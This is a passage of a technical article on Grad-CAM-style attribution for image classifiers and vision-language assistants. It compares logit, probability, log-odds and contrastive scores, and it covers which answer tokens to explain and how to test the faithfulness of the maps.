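Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, point out that if this amount depends on the image, it changes the gradients of the logits but not those of the probabilities. Two networks can therefore give identical probabilities for every image but different Grad-CAM maps from their logits.

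*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) compares two networks that classify images identically. The first is VGG19, an image classifier. The second is the same network, except that the activations in the top left cell of the last pooling layer are summed over all channels, multiplied by 10 and added to every logit. Grad-CAM maps of a logit in the altered network highlight the top left corner, whether the target is a football or a maze, while maps of a probability are the same for both networks.

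In a language model too, adding one fixed vector $c$ to every column of the output matrix shifts every logit by $c\cdot n$ and changes no probability. Training doesn't determine $c$, because the loss depends only on the probabilities. The choice of $c$ doesn't affect the log-probability or the difference between two logits, since $c$ cancels in their starting vectors.

The VGG19 experiment proves that a large shift is possible, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces one. Some evidence suggests that the shift can be small. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025, *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*) compared maps of one logit with maps from which they had subtracted the average over the other classes. In a classifier of 200 bird species, the two looked extremely similar. A large shift common to all classes would have appeared in the average, so subtracting it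 would have changed the maps. To check an assistant, a user can map the mean of all its logits and compare it with the map of the chosen token's logit before rescaling either one.

### When the scores give the same map

The probability and the log-probability of one token always give the same map after scaling, because

$$\nabla p_t=p_t\,\nabla\log p_t$$

and $p_t$ is a single positive number that multiplies the whole map. When Lerma and Lucas tried both in Grad-CAM, they could barely see a difference. The two scores did differ in a related method that combines gradients from a series of altered images. There $p_t$ varies from image to image, so the probability gives more weight to the images in which the answer is likely. The same applies to averaging maps over noisy copies of an image, as LLaVA-CAM does, unless the software rescales each copy's map first. The equivalence also breaks down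 for sums over several answer tokens.

If only two answers are possible, the difference between their logits gives the same map too:

$$\nabla\log p_{\text{yes}}=(1-p_{\text{yes}})\,\nabla(z_{\text{yes}}-z_{\text{no}}),\qquad \nabla p_{\text{yes}}=p_{\text{yes}}(1-p_{\text{yes}})\,\nabla(z_{\text{yes}}-z_{\text{no}})$$

A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, but this is a good approximation when "yes" and "no" have nearly all the probability. In the traffic light example, the remaining probability of 0.09 gives the casing a small positive value in the log-probability map. As that remainder shrinks, the casing's value relative to the lamp's goes to zero.

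### Confident answers and rounding

The factor $1-p_t$ also appears with a full vocabulary. Dividing each other token's probability by $1-p_t$ gives its share of the probability that the chosen token does not have, $\beta_v=p_v/(1-p_t)$. The log-probability gradient is then

$$\nabla\log p_t=(1-p_t)\Big(\nabla z_t-\sum_{v\neq t}\beta_v\nabla z_v\Big)$$

At a probability of 0.9, the factor is 0.1, and at 0.9999 it is 0.0001. This shrinkage is the usual objection to scores taken after the softmax. In Cai's example, the classifier ResNet-18 recognised an axolotl in a photograph with a probability above $1-10^{-15}$. The map computed from the probability failed to highlight the animal, but the map computed from the logit worked.

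The problem comes from rounding. In exact arithmetic, rescaling would remove the factor because it is the same for every patch. But the common 16-bit format bfloat16 has no values between about 0.996 and 1, so if the software stores the probability in this format, anything above about 0.998 rounds to exactly 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, the limit is about 0.99999997, which the axolotl's probability also exceeds.

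Rounding may produce a wrong map instead of a blank one. When $p_t$ rounds to 1, the coefficient of the chosen token's gradient becomes zero, but the very small probabilities of the other tokens can remain nonzero, because floating-point formats represent small numbers much more finely than numbers near 1. Suppose two patches have values (2, 1) in the map of the chosen token's logit and (1, −1) in the map of its only serious rival's logit. The correct map is proportional to their difference, (1, 2). After rounding, only the rival's part remains, with its sign reversed, giving (−1, 1). The ReLU then removes the first patch, and rescaling gives the second full brightness.

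Converting the logits to 32-bit numbers before the softmax avoids most of these errors. A more thorough remedy is to differentiate the log-odds, the logarithm of $p_t/(1-p_t)$:

$$\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}=z_t-\log\sum_{v\neq t}e^{z_v}$$

Its gradient is the bracket in the previous formula without the factor $1-p_t$, so the map is the same as for the log-probability but doesn't fade as $p_t$ approaches 1. In PyTorch, the second term is a `logsumexp` over all the logits except the chosen one.

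In *Why Not Other Classes?*, Wang and Wang arrived at the same bracketed expression as a method for explaining image classifiers, which they called weighted contrast. They wanted features that distinguish a class from the others, since a feature that matters for one class may also matter for another.

Even without rounding, the contrast is less definite for a confident answer. If "dog" has a probability of 0.9999, the remaining 0.0001 may be spread over hundreds of tokens, including fragments and punctuation. The weights $\beta_v$ still add up to 1, but the average over these tokens does not correspond to any alternative a person would have in mind. A user who wants to compare "dog" with a particular alternative has to choose that token.

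### Tests on image classifiers

Eriksson and colleagues reproduced Wang and Wang's experiments with their own code. On the bird classifier, they selected images in which the second most likely species had a probability above 0.1. They made Grad-CAM maps without the ReLU and blurred everything outside the regions with positive values, altering the same number of pixels for both scores. They then measured a species' share of the combined probability of the top two.

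For the most likely species, this share was 0.712 on the intact image. It rose to 0.747 with the regions from the logit map and to 0.858 with those from the probability map. The gap between the two maps was wider for the runner-up, whose share rose from 0.288 to 0.461 with the logit map and to 0.759 with the probability map. The positive regions of the runner-up's logit map were therefore not enough, on average, to make it the more likely species.

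The choice between logit and probability made little difference when one species dominated. In images where the second species had a probability below 0.1, the top species' share was 0.985 at the start, 0.981 with the logit map and 0.979 with the probability map. When only the negative regions were kept, the shares still differed somewhat, at 0.442 and 0.351. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that the maps of the many unlikely classes tend to cancel, leaving something close to the logit map. They also found that the gradient is usually larger for classes with higher logits, so the top class's map dominates the comparison.

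As Eriksson and colleagues acknowledge, the main result is unsurprising, because a map built from the gradient of the probability should do well on a test that measures probability. The test is still relevant to users who want to know why the model gave one answer rather than another, since probability decides that, but it is less informative about where an object is.

Changing the score also can't make up for a poor target layer. When the same group applied Grad-CAM to a vision transformer trained on photographs of food, most of the maps seemed unrelated to the image. They got more convincing results from a method that traces gradient-weighted attention through the layers, and differentiating the probability added detail when two dishes were about equally likely.

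Cai proposed adding the logit and the log-probability together, so that the logit prevents the map from fading when the model is confident. The gradient of the sum is

$$\nabla(z_t+\log p_t)=\nabla z_t+\sum_{v\neq t}p_v\,(\nabla z_t-\nabla z_v)$$

Cai compared the three scores in ResNet-18 on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. One test measured how much the probability of the predicted class fell when each image was multiplied by its heatmap, so a small drop is good. Another multiplied the image by one minus the heatmap, so a large drop is good.

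| Score | Drop with highlighted regions kept | Drop with them removed | Total brightness of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 30.2 | 42.2 | 27.6 |
| Probability | 32.6 | 38.9 | 28.9 |
| Logit plus log-probability | 18.7 | 51.9 | 38.7 |

The combined score looks much better, but its maps are also brighter overall. A brighter map keeps more of the image in one test and removes more of it in the other, which improves both results even if the extra brightness is in the wrong place. The size of the gain is also hard to explain from the formula, because the combined gradient is almost the same as the logit's when the model is confident.

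For an assistant, the sum has the further drawback of keeping the logit's sensitivity to shared shifts. In the traffic light example, it gives the casing 1.09 and the lamp 0.79, so the casing ranks first again. The log-odds solve the fading problem without bringing back the shared evidence.

Lerma and Lucas generally favour using scores after the softmax. One of their arguments is that the gradient of the log-probability is the negative of the training loss gradient, so it captures every way an activation affects what the network learned to do. They make an exception for methods affected by vanishing gradients, and name Grad-CAM as one that may do better with logits. Because the exception is based on vanishing gradients, the case for it is much weaker if the user differentiates the log-odds.

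### Choosing the alternative

Contrastive scores have been used for longer in text-only language models. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) argues that a single-token explanation mixes the evidence for many decisions, including the word's part of speech, number and meaning. In one example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". The single-token explanation gave most weight to "from", which calls for a verb ending in "-ing". Comparing "barking" with "crying" highlighted "dog", and comparing it with "walking" highlighted "stop".

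"Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations" tests three methods on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. One method multiplies each input word's vector by its gradient and adds up the products, which is the elementwise formula without the ReLU. The test sentences come in pairs that differ by one word, and only one sentence in each pair is grammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" requires "themselves". Across 12 types of grammatical rule, contrastive explanations, which explain why the model prefers one word over the other, generally ranked words like "teenagers" higher than explanations of a single word's prediction did.

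The benefit to people was smaller. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw a text and two possible next words, and guessed which word GPT-2 had given the higher probability. They were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 64.0% with the ordinary gradient explanation and 65.6% with the contrastive one. These results support contrastive explanations, but they cover only words in a text, not image regions.

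The obvious alternative to "yes" in a yes-or-no question is "no", and in a multiple-choice question it is the letter of another option. For an open question, a user can take the most likely token that would change the meaning of the answer. The token with the second-highest logit is often a bad choice, because it may be a synonym of the answer or the same word capitalized, such as "Yes" for "yes".

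Synonyms are also a problem for the log-probability. Suppose the logits are 2 for "dog", 2 for "puppy" and 0 for "cat". The animal's body raises "dog" and "puppy" by 1 each, while its grey muzzle raises "dog" by 0.5 and lowers "puppy" by 0.5. In the log-probability map of "dog", the body gets only 0.06 and the muzzle gets 0.5. The map shows why the model wrote "dog" rather than "puppy", which is probably not what the user wanted to know. The logit map, with 1 for the body and 0.5 for the muzzle, is more useful here.

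Another solution is to treat the synonyms as one answer and differentiate the logarithm of their total probability. If $S$ is the set of acceptable tokens and $P_S$ is their total probability, then

$$\nabla\log P_S=\sum_{v\in S}\frac{p_v}{P_S}\nabla z_v-\sum_v p_v\nabla z_v$$

With "dog" and "puppy" in the set, the body still gets 0.06 but the muzzle gets zero, so the rescaled map shows only the body. The same method can merge "Yes" and "yes".

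A contrast does not have to be a difference between logits. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) describes Grad-CAM maps that answer the question "Why P, rather than Q?", where P is the predicted class and Q is an alternative. The score is a loss between P and Q, according to tutorial slides by AlRegib and Prabhushankar (2023). If this is the cross-entropy loss with Q as the label, the score is the negative log-probability of Q, and its gradient is

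$$-\nabla\log p_Q=\sum_v p_v\nabla z_v-\nabla z_Q$$

When the model is almost certain of answer P, the gradient of $-\log p_Q$ is close to $\nabla z_P-\nabla z_Q$, the gradient of the difference between the two logits. Unlike the gradient of $\log p_P$, it does not approach zero. When several answers are plausible, it compares Q with all of them, not only with P.

### The ReLU and the sign of the score

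Without the ReLU, the map of "yes" minus "no" is the negative of the map of "no" minus "yes". With it, each map shows only the patches that favour one answer. If three patches have values of 3, −2 and 0 for "yes" minus "no", that heatmap shows only the first patch and the reverse heatmap shows only the second. A user would need both maps to see all the evidence. Eriksson and colleagues left out the ReLU and coloured positive values red and negative values blue. In every bird image they show, the logit map had more negative area than positive.

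Sign errors are easy to make because training code normally returns the loss, which is the negative log-probability. A user who differentiates the loss and then applies the ReLU gets a map of the evidence against the answer, which can look just as tidy as the intended map. Some people reverse the sign on purpose. AlRegib and Prabhushankar describe negated gradients as a way to ask what would happen if a region were absent.

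Because of the ReLU, subtracting two finished heatmaps also does not give the map of the difference. Suppose the values for two patches are (−1, 2) for "yes" and (−3, 1) for "no". The difference is (2, 1), so the first patch favours "yes" most, because it lowers "no" by more than it lowers "yes". Applying the ReLU first gives (0, 2) and (0, 1), and their difference, (0, 1), omits the first patch. The subtraction has to come before both the ReLU and any rescaling.

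Variants that apply a ReLU to each channel before summing the channels are especially unsuitable for contrasts, because they discard the negative terms that should cancel the shared evidence. The Grad-CAM baseline in DEX-AR is one of these variants. Cai tested such variants on a photograph of a cat and a dog, using ResNet-18's least likely class, an orchid, as the target. They still highlighted the animals, while ordinary Grad-CAM highlighted essentially nothing, which is more sensible because the photograph contains no orchid.

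### Maps of an answer the model rejected

Users may want a map for an answer that the model did not give, for instance to see why it missed the correct one. Such a map shows what pushes the model towards that answer, which may not be much. In the traffic light example, the logit of "no" has a value of 1 at the casing and −0.5 at the lamp, so the heatmap for "no" peaks at the casing, as does the heatmap for "yes". Someone comparing the two might conclude that the model used the casing as evidence for both answers, although the casing had no effect on which one it chose.

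The log-probability of "no" gives the casing a score of 0.09 and the lamp −0.71. The ReLU removes the lamp, and rescaling then shows the casing at full brightness. The difference "no" minus "yes" gives scores of 0 and −1, so the ReLU leaves a blank map, which is informative because neither patch favours "no" over "yes". A user needs the values before rescaling to tell weak support from strong in the other maps.

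The log-probability map of a rejected answer does not fade, since $1-p_t$ is close to 1 when $p_t$ is small. If the model is nearly certain of "yes", the log-probability map of "no" is almost the same as the map of "no" minus "yes". When the model answers wrongly, the most direct score is often the logit of its answer minus that of the correct one. Positive regions in the resulting map pushed the model toward the wrong answer, while negative regions supported the correct answer but were outweighed.

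### Logits from intermediate layers

All of these scores use the model's final logits. In DEX-AR, Bousselham and colleagues instead compute a separate logit from each layer's hidden state and differentiate it with respect to that layer's attention weights to isolate the layer's contribution. No later layers lie between the score and the attention weights, so the gradient covers a shorter and simpler path than the final logit's gradient would.

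The idea doesn't carry over directly to a Grad-CAM map of hidden states, because a logit computed after layer 15 has zero gradient at the visual tokens' outputs from layer 15, just as the final logit does at the last layer. A logit from layer 20 does work if the target is the output of layer 10. The map then covers what the last position takes from the image in layers 11 to 20, directly or through other text tokens, but nothing later. The user should first check that the chosen token already has a high probability at layer 20. Otherwise, the map explains a score that has little to do with the final answer.

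## Which words of the answer should the map explain?

Suppose a user shows an assistant a photograph of a monkey and asks what the animal is holding. The model answers "The monkey is holding a banana." The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, splits "banana" into "ba", "nan" and "a". The answer then has nine tokens, and a user could explain any of them or several together:

| Target | What its score measures |
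|---|---|
| "The" | How the model starts the sentence |
| "ba" | The choice of a word that starts with "ba" |
| "nan" | The spelling, once the word has started with "ba" |
| "ba", "nan" and "a" together | The choice of "banana" |
| The whole sentence | Every choice in the answer, including its wording |

The first token is the easiest target because it needs only one run of the prompt. It works well when it is the answer, as with "Yes" or "No", but poorly when the model starts with "The" or "There is". Chen, Guo and colleagues used this target to study hallucinated objects. When a model wrongly answered "Yes", they explained "No" at the same position to find regions that would support the correct answer.

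In a multiple-choice question, the model can give its whole answer in one token, the option letter. But "B" means "banana" only in that prompt, and its logit also rises with anything that makes the model more likely to answer with a letter. Subtracting the logit of another option's letter removes the part that both letters share. A user can also reorder the options and make the map again. Regions that stay bright are more likely to relate to the banana than to the letter.

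### Reading the score at the right position

The logits for a token come from the position before it, so a user who wants to explain "ba" has to take its score at the article "a". The score for the first answer token comes from the last token of the prompt.

Code that reads the logits one position too late, at "ba" itself, may explain the next token, "nan". If it looks up the logit of "ba" at that position, it explains why the model might write "ba" twice in a row. Both mistakes produce a normal-looking heatmap. To catch them, a user can print the most probable token at the chosen position, which should be the target if the model always picks the most probable token.

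### Words that follow from the text

A model's probability for an answer is a product with one factor per token:

$$p(a_1,\dots,a_n\mid I,Q)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(a_t\mid a_{<t},I,Q)$$

where $I$ is the image, $Q$ is the question and $a_{<t}$ stands for the answer tokens before $a_t$. Differentiating the factor for "nan" holds "ba" fixed. The gradient still follows image information that the hidden states at earlier answer positions contain. But it leaves out the image's effect on the choice of "ba", because picking a token is a discrete step with no gradient.

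Suppose blurring the photograph lowers the probability of "ba" from 0.8 to 0.1, but that of "nan" only from 0.99 to 0.98. Almost all the evidence for the banana is in the score for "ba". The log-probability map of "nan" would probably be very faint, though rescaling would make it look as strong as the map of "ba". The logit map of "nan" may not be faint, because the image can change the logit without changing a probability that is already close to 1. Li and colleagues found that, in a caption from the 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL, plain activation maps were brighter for "with" and the full stop than for the objects.

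*Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* reports that LLaVA-1.5 identified a painting as the work of Leonardo da Vinci. Fully blurring the image hardly changed the probabilities of "ardo", "da", "V" and "inci", or those of "was" and "by". Bousselham and colleagues describe a similar case in which the model wrote "suitcase" as two tokens, "suit" and "case". Their method, DEX-AR, marked a pile of suitcases for "suit" and almost nothing for "case". DEX-AR is designed to suppress tokens that seem to follow from the text, which partly explains the nearly blank map for "case".

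Zhang, Yadav and colleagues found some evidence against this. They repeated their attention-blocking experiments on the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 with the last token of the answer instead of the first, and the results were similar. However, most of the answers were a single word or phrase, so the first and last tokens may often have been the same. In a phrase such as "light blue", the last token can also carry visual information of its own.

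The first piece of a word is not always enough to target. If "banana" is split after "ba", the first piece could also begin "basket" or "ball", so the evidence that separates a banana from a basket affects the second piece. Adding the log-probabilities of all the pieces avoids having to choose one piece, because the sum is the log-probability of the whole word given the text before it.

### Answers that follow written reasoning

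The same problem is larger when a model reasons in writing before it answers. Suppose it writes "The sign is red and has eight sides, so it is a stop sign. The answer is B." By the time it reaches "B", the text has settled the matter. If $r$ is the reasoning, the gradients satisfy

$$\nabla\log p(r,\text{B}\mid I,Q)=\nabla\log p(r\mid I,Q)+\nabla\log p(\text{B}\mid r,I,Q)$$

A map of "B" covers only the last term. It could be nearly blank even though the model got the sign's colour and shape from the image, and a reader might conclude that the model had not used the image. The better targets are the words that first state what is in the image, here "red" and "eight".

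A user can test whether the final letter still depends on the image by blurring the image, keeping the reasoning text fixed and comparing the probability of "B" before and after. If the probability barely changes, a map of "B" will show little of use. If it falls, the model is still using the image at that point, and the map can show which parts.

When the model is asked to answer without reasoning first, the letter it gives depends more directly on the image. But the model then computes its answer differently, so the map doesn't explain the answer it would give after reasoning, even if the letter is the same.

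In principle, a user could also explain the letter across all the reasoning the model might have written. The probability of "B" is then an average over reasoning texts, and its gradient is

$$\nabla p(\text{B}\mid I,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\nabla p(\text{B}\mid r,I,Q)+p(\text{B}\mid r,I,Q)\,\nabla\log p(r\mid I,Q)\big]$$

The second term restores the image's effect on the reasoning. Estimating the average takes many sampled texts, each with its own backward pass, and long texts make the estimate noisy.

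### Adding up scores over several tokens

To explain a phrase or sentence, a user can add the token scores and differentiate the total, which takes one backward pass regardless of the answer's length. The choice of score matters more here than for a single token, because it also determines how much weight each token gets.

Summing the logits does not down-weight words that follow from the text. Each token adds its full logit gradient, including the gradient of any shift that all the logits share, so in a long answer the other words can outweigh the few that depend on the image.

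To explain a whole sentence, Grad-CAM can use the gradient of the sentence's log-likelihood, which is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. The gradient of the sentence's probability gives the same map after rescaling, but that probability is a product of token probabilities, and for a long answer it may be too small for the number format to represent.

Let $c_t$ be the gradient of the log-odds of token $t$, which compares the token with its alternatives. The results for single tokens in the previous section then give

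$$\nabla\sum_t\log p_t=\sum_t(1-p_t)\,c_t,\qquad \nabla\sum_t p_t=\sum_t p_t(1-p_t)\,c_t$$

The factors in front of $c_t$ are the weights that each sum gives to a token:

| Token's probability | Weight in summed log-probabilities | Weight in summed probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Summing probabilities instead of log-probabilities gives likely tokens more weight relative to unlikely ones. With either sum, a token with probability 0.99 gets almost no weight, which helps for "nan" but hurts for a word that is likely because the object is visible in the image.

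For example, suppose a caption contains "dog", with a probability of 0.99, and "shows", with a probability of 0.4 because "features" was equally likely. Suppose also that the log-odds gradient for "dog" is 10 at the dog and 0 at the wall, while the gradient for "shows" is 0 at the dog and 1 at the wall. In the map of summed log-probabilities, the dog's value is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 and the wall's is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. In the map of summed probabilities, the values are 0.10 for the dog and 0.24 for the wall. The wall is brighter in both maps because the choice between "shows" and "features" was uncertain.

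Summing the log-odds would give the dog 10 and the wall 1, but it would also count "nan" in full. Summing is a good choice only after the user has decided which tokens to include.

Another approach is to make a map for each token, rescale each one and then add them. This gives faint maps the same influence as strong ones. If two patches have values of (8, 2) for "banana" and (0.01, 0.02) for the full stop, min-max scaling turns these into (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their sum is (1, 1), so the combined map no longer favours the first patch. Adding the original values gives (8.01, 2.02).

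In DEX-AR, Bousselham and colleagues scale each token's map and then multiply it by a weight meant to remove filler words. The Grad-CAM baseline in their comparison simply adds the unscaled maps, so any difference between the two methods comes partly from how they combine the tokens' maps.

Separate maps also need one backward pass per token. They are worth computing if the user wants to look at them one by one. Otherwise, the user can take a weighted sum of the token scores, with fixed weights, and differentiate it once. If the target layer is the same, this gives exactly the weighted sum of the separate maps before the ReLU is applied.

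### Finding the tokens that depend on the image

The most direct way to find the relevant tokens is to compare their probabilities with and without the image. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* computes, for each token of the original answer,

$$\mathrm{LLR}_t=\log p(a_t\mid a_{<t},I,Q)-\log p(a_t\mid a_{<t},\tilde I,Q)$$

where $\tilde I$ is a fully blurred copy of the image. The method keeps the tokens whose ratio exceeds a threshold and sums their log-probabilities. It takes only two forward passes, because each pass gives the probabilities of all the answer tokens at once. In the monkey example, "ba" has a ratio of 2.08 and "nan" has one of 0.01.

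The method always leaves out the first token, which often sets the structure of the sentence and so changes when the image is blurred. Leaving it out makes sense for long answers, but when the answer is just "Yes" or "B", nothing remains to explain, so the user should keep the first token.

The researchers compared this selection with the probability of the whole sentence on LLaVA-1.5, using insertion and deletion tests. The tests reveal or remove image regions in the order the map ranks them and record how the answer's probability changes. A good map has a high insertion score and a low deletion score.

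| Dataset | Deletion, selected tokens | Deletion, whole sentence | Insertion, selected tokens | Insertion, whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMVP | 0.366 | 0.403 | 0.811 | 0.784 |
| MMStar | 0.292 | 0.286 | 0.953 | 0.906 |
| CV-Bench | 0.402 | 0.409 | 0.965 | 0.967 |

The gains from selection are small, and in two of the six comparisons it made the results worse. One reason may be that a token whose probability never changes adds only a constant to the log-likelihood, so it contributes no gradient. Selection should help more with summed logits, where such tokens can still have large gradients. The maps in this test came from a method that optimises a mask over the image, so the gains may differ in size with Grad-CAM.

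The comparison can also show that the answer depends little on the image, which leaves little to map. On MMVP, a set of questions about images that CLIP distinguishes poorly, blurring the image lowered the probability of LLaVA-1.5's answer by less than 30% in a quarter of cases.

DEX-AR needs no blurred image, because it reuses the attention gradients that it computes for its maps. For each token, it takes the largest gradient for attention to the image, $S_{\text{img}}$, and the largest for attention to the text, $S_{\text{text}}$, over all layers and heads. The token's weight is

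$$\delta_t=\max(0,\;S_{\text{img}}-S_{\text{text}})$$

Bousselham and colleagues use the largest gradient instead of the average so that a small object, such as a tennis ball, can count as much as a large area of sky.

They tested the filter on sentences they built themselves, such as "I see a bus as well as a car as well as a person", so they knew which words were filler. With LLaVA-1.5, the share of the explanation's energy (its total brightness) inside the correct mask was 44.96% without filtering and 92.50% with the filler filter alone. Adding a filter on attention heads raised it to 95.04%.

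The mask in this test probably marks words rather than pixels, since the dataset labels every token as content or filler, and DEX-AR scored only 27.75% when the same group measured energy inside object outlines on ordinary Pascal VOC images. If so, the result shows that the filter can recognise filler, not that the final heatmap fits the objects better. The filler was also easy to recognise because the same phrase kept recurring. In a sentence that a model writes itself, a small word such as "on" or "under" may depend heavily on the image.

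The filter could also discard words that depend on the image. In many of the questions that Zhang, Yadav and colleagues studied, visual information passed first to the question tokens and then from them to the last position. For an answer like that, $S_{\text{text}}$ could be larger than $S_{\text{img}}$ even though the evidence came from the picture. Comparing with a blurred image avoids this problem, because blurring affects visual information whether it reaches the last position directly or through the question tokens.

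Shen (2025), in *GLIMPSE*, weights tokens by something else entirely. The method multiplies attention weights by their gradients and carries the results through the layers, which gives each answer token a relevance score for every image patch and every prompt token. In the combined image map, the weight of token $t$ is

$$\beta_t=\frac{p_t\,a_t}{\sum_k p_k\,a_k}$$

where $p_t$ is the token's probability and $a_t$ is its average relevance to the prompt. A token therefore counts for more if the model was confident about it and it relates to the question. Neither factor measures whether the token depends on the image.

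Shen tested the weights on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL by comparing its maps with human attention maps for the same questions. The rank correlation was 0.250 when the weights used both prompt relevance and confidence, 0.203 with confidence alone, 0.185 with prompt relevance alone and 0.182 with neither. The weights bring the maps closer to where people look, but a model may use different evidence than people do.

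Confidence weighting also reduces the influence of some errors. In one answer about dishes of food, the model mentioned noodles that were not there, but its confidence in the word was low, so the word had little effect on the combined map. The weighting is useful for summarizing the answer, but a user who wants to know why the model mentioned noodles should map that word separately.

DEX-AR and GLIMPSE also treat function words differently. DEX-AR is designed to remove them from the combined map. GLIMPSE keeps them because, Shen argues, they matter for predicting later words and often have clean maps of their own.

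### Subtracting the maps of earlier words

*Token Activation Map* deals with a related problem. When a caption mentions a plate and then a fork, the map for "fork" may also light up the plate. Li and colleagues estimate this interference by averaging the maps of all the earlier prompt and answer tokens, weighted by how closely each relates to the current token. If $A$ is the current token's map and $E$ is the average, the corrected map is $A-sE$, with the scale $s$ chosen to make the remainder as small as possible in the least-squares sense:

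$$s=\frac{A\cdot E}{E\cdot E}$$

A noise filter and a ReLU follow. Suppose the map for "fork" has values of 3 on the plate and 2 on the fork, the map for "plate" has values of 4 on the plate and 0 on the fork, and "plate" is the only earlier token. Then $s=12/16=0.75$, and the corrected map for "fork" has values of 0 on the plate and 2 on the fork.

The subtraction makes the map more specific to the word, but it also removes whatever the two maps have in common. That may include real evidence, such as the plate if the model used it to recognise the fork.

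Token Activation Map exempts earlier copies of the same token, because the first "cat" in a sentence could otherwise erase the map for the second. Bousselham and colleagues object that both copies start from the same map, so the method has trouble with "a gray cat is sitting next to an orange cat". The starting map multiplies the visual tokens' final hidden states by the output-matrix column for "cat", and neither changes between the two mentions. As an earlier section explained, those hidden states have no effect on the answer in a model like LLaVA-1.5. The method can therefore show where the image resembles a word without showing what the model used to write it. A gradient taken at an earlier layer can differ between the two mentions of "cat".

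Li and colleagues tested the correction on captions from the 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL. One score measured how much the maps of object words overlapped the objects' outlines, and another measured how little the maps of function words highlighted.

| Version | Object words | Function words |
|---|---|---|
| Plain map | 21.2 | 51.9 |
| Context correction only | 22.4 | 69.0 |
| Noise filter only | 24.8 | 43.3 |
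| Both | 27.4 | 68.4 |

On its own, the context correction mostly darkens the maps of function words and barely improves those of objects. Li and colleagues report the same pattern in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, where the full method raised the object score from 23.2 to 27.7 and the function-word score from 43.2 to 61.4. The function-word score assumes that these words should have dark maps, so it can't show whether they sometimes depend on the image.

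### Evidence that cancels out

Chen, Guo and colleagues object to choosing tokens by comparing their probabilities with and without the image, because a token's probability may rise and then fall as regions are added. Suppose "dog" has a probability of 0.5 without the image. Adding the animal's ears raises it to 0.7, and then adding its face raises it to 0.9. Adding the snowy background, which suggests a wolf, brings it back to 0.5. The comparison gives a difference of zero, even though parts of the image affect the probability.

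Their method, EAGLE, instead adds the regions in the order it has ranked them and sums how far the probability lies above its lowest value:

$$I_t=\sum_{r}\Big(p_t(r)-\min_j p_t(j)\Big)$$

where $p_t(r)$ is the token's probability with the first $r$ regions visible. For "dog", this gives 0.2 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.6. A token that stays at 0.5 throughout gets zero.

The objection is correct and matters for Grad-CAM. A signed map of "dog" could show both the face and the snow, but a selection rule that compares the full and blurred images would drop the word before anyone made the map. But the comparison mostly errs by missing tokens rather than adding wrong ones, because a token whose probability differs between the two images depends on the image in some way.

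EAGLE's score also has weaknesses. It can never be negative, so small random changes add up, and it has no natural threshold for calling a token visual. The search orders the regions to favour the chosen tokens, which may exaggerate their dependence on the image. It also takes far more model runs than the simple comparison, which needs only two. Chen, Guo and colleagues use the simple comparison in part of their evaluation, where they pick out "sensitive" tokens by how much their scores change when the whole image is masked.

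One argument for EAGLE is that it does not need token selection, because words that follow from the text do not disturb its ranking. This is true when a word's probability stays constant across sets of regions, since the word then adds the same amount to each set's score. But summed probabilities and log-probabilities have the same property in Grad-CAM, so this is not an advantage over gradient methods in general.

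A way to detect cancelling evidence that takes less computation is to blur the whole image, then blur parts of it separately, such as each quarter. With the answer text fixed, using quarters takes six forward passes, including one on the original image, and each pass gives the probability of every answer token. A token is worth mapping if any of the blurs clearly changes its probability. In the example above, blurring the quarter with the dog's face should lower the probability of "dog", even though blurring the whole image leaves it at 0.5.

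## Do the maps identify the evidence the model used?

A map for the word "train" can be judged on overlap, meaning whether its bright regions cover the train, or on faithfulness, meaning whether they cover whatever the model's answer depended on. The two often coincide because a model usually recognises a train from the train itself. But if the model wrote "train" because of the railway tracks, a faithful map marks the tracks and scores badly on overlap. Bousselham and colleagues show a map from LLaVA-1.5 that marks the tracks, but only a test of faithfulness can establish whether the model relied on them.

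### Measuring overlap

Overlap tests compare the map with a hand-drawn outline of the object. The most common measure is IoU (intersection over union). The tester keeps the part of the map above a chosen brightness, then divides the area it shares with the object by the total area the two cover together. The pointing game checks only whether the map's brightest point falls on the object.

IoU depends heavily on the threshold. Bousselham and colleagues try 20 thresholds on each map and keep the best result, while Li and colleagues derive one threshold from each map's values. Scores from the two studies are therefore not comparable.

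Even a map with no information scores above zero. At the lowest threshold, almost any map covers nearly the whole image, so its best IoU is at least about the object's share of the image. In the tests by Bousselham and colleagues, raw attention scored between 19.1 and 21.2 on four quite different models. That looks like this minimum, although they do not report the score of a uniform map.

### Measuring faithfulness

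Insertion and deletion tests need no outline. The tester divides the image into $N$ regions and ranks them by their brightness in the map. The deletion test replaces the regions one by one, brightest first, with a fill such as grey or a blurred copy of the image. The insertion test starts with an image that is all fill and restores the regions in the same order.

Let $f(S)$ be the answer's probability when only the regions in $S$ are visible, let $V$ be the set of all regions, and let $S_k$ be the first $k$ in the ranking. The two scores are the average heights of the curves:

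$$\text{Ins}=\frac{1}{N+1}\sum_{k=0}^{N} f(S_k),\qquad \text{Del}=\frac{1}{N+1}\sum_{k=0}^{N} f(V\setminus S_k)$$

A faithful map should have a high insertion score and a low deletion score.

Li and colleagues argue that such tests are invalid for assistants because a masked image makes the model write different text, so they measure only overlap. This objection applies if the model writes a new answer for every masked image, but the tester can instead keep the original answer and compute its probability. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines its response score this way, with the earlier words fixed. The later words then follow text that the model might not have written for the masked image, a problem that one-word answers avoid.

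### What a random ranking scores

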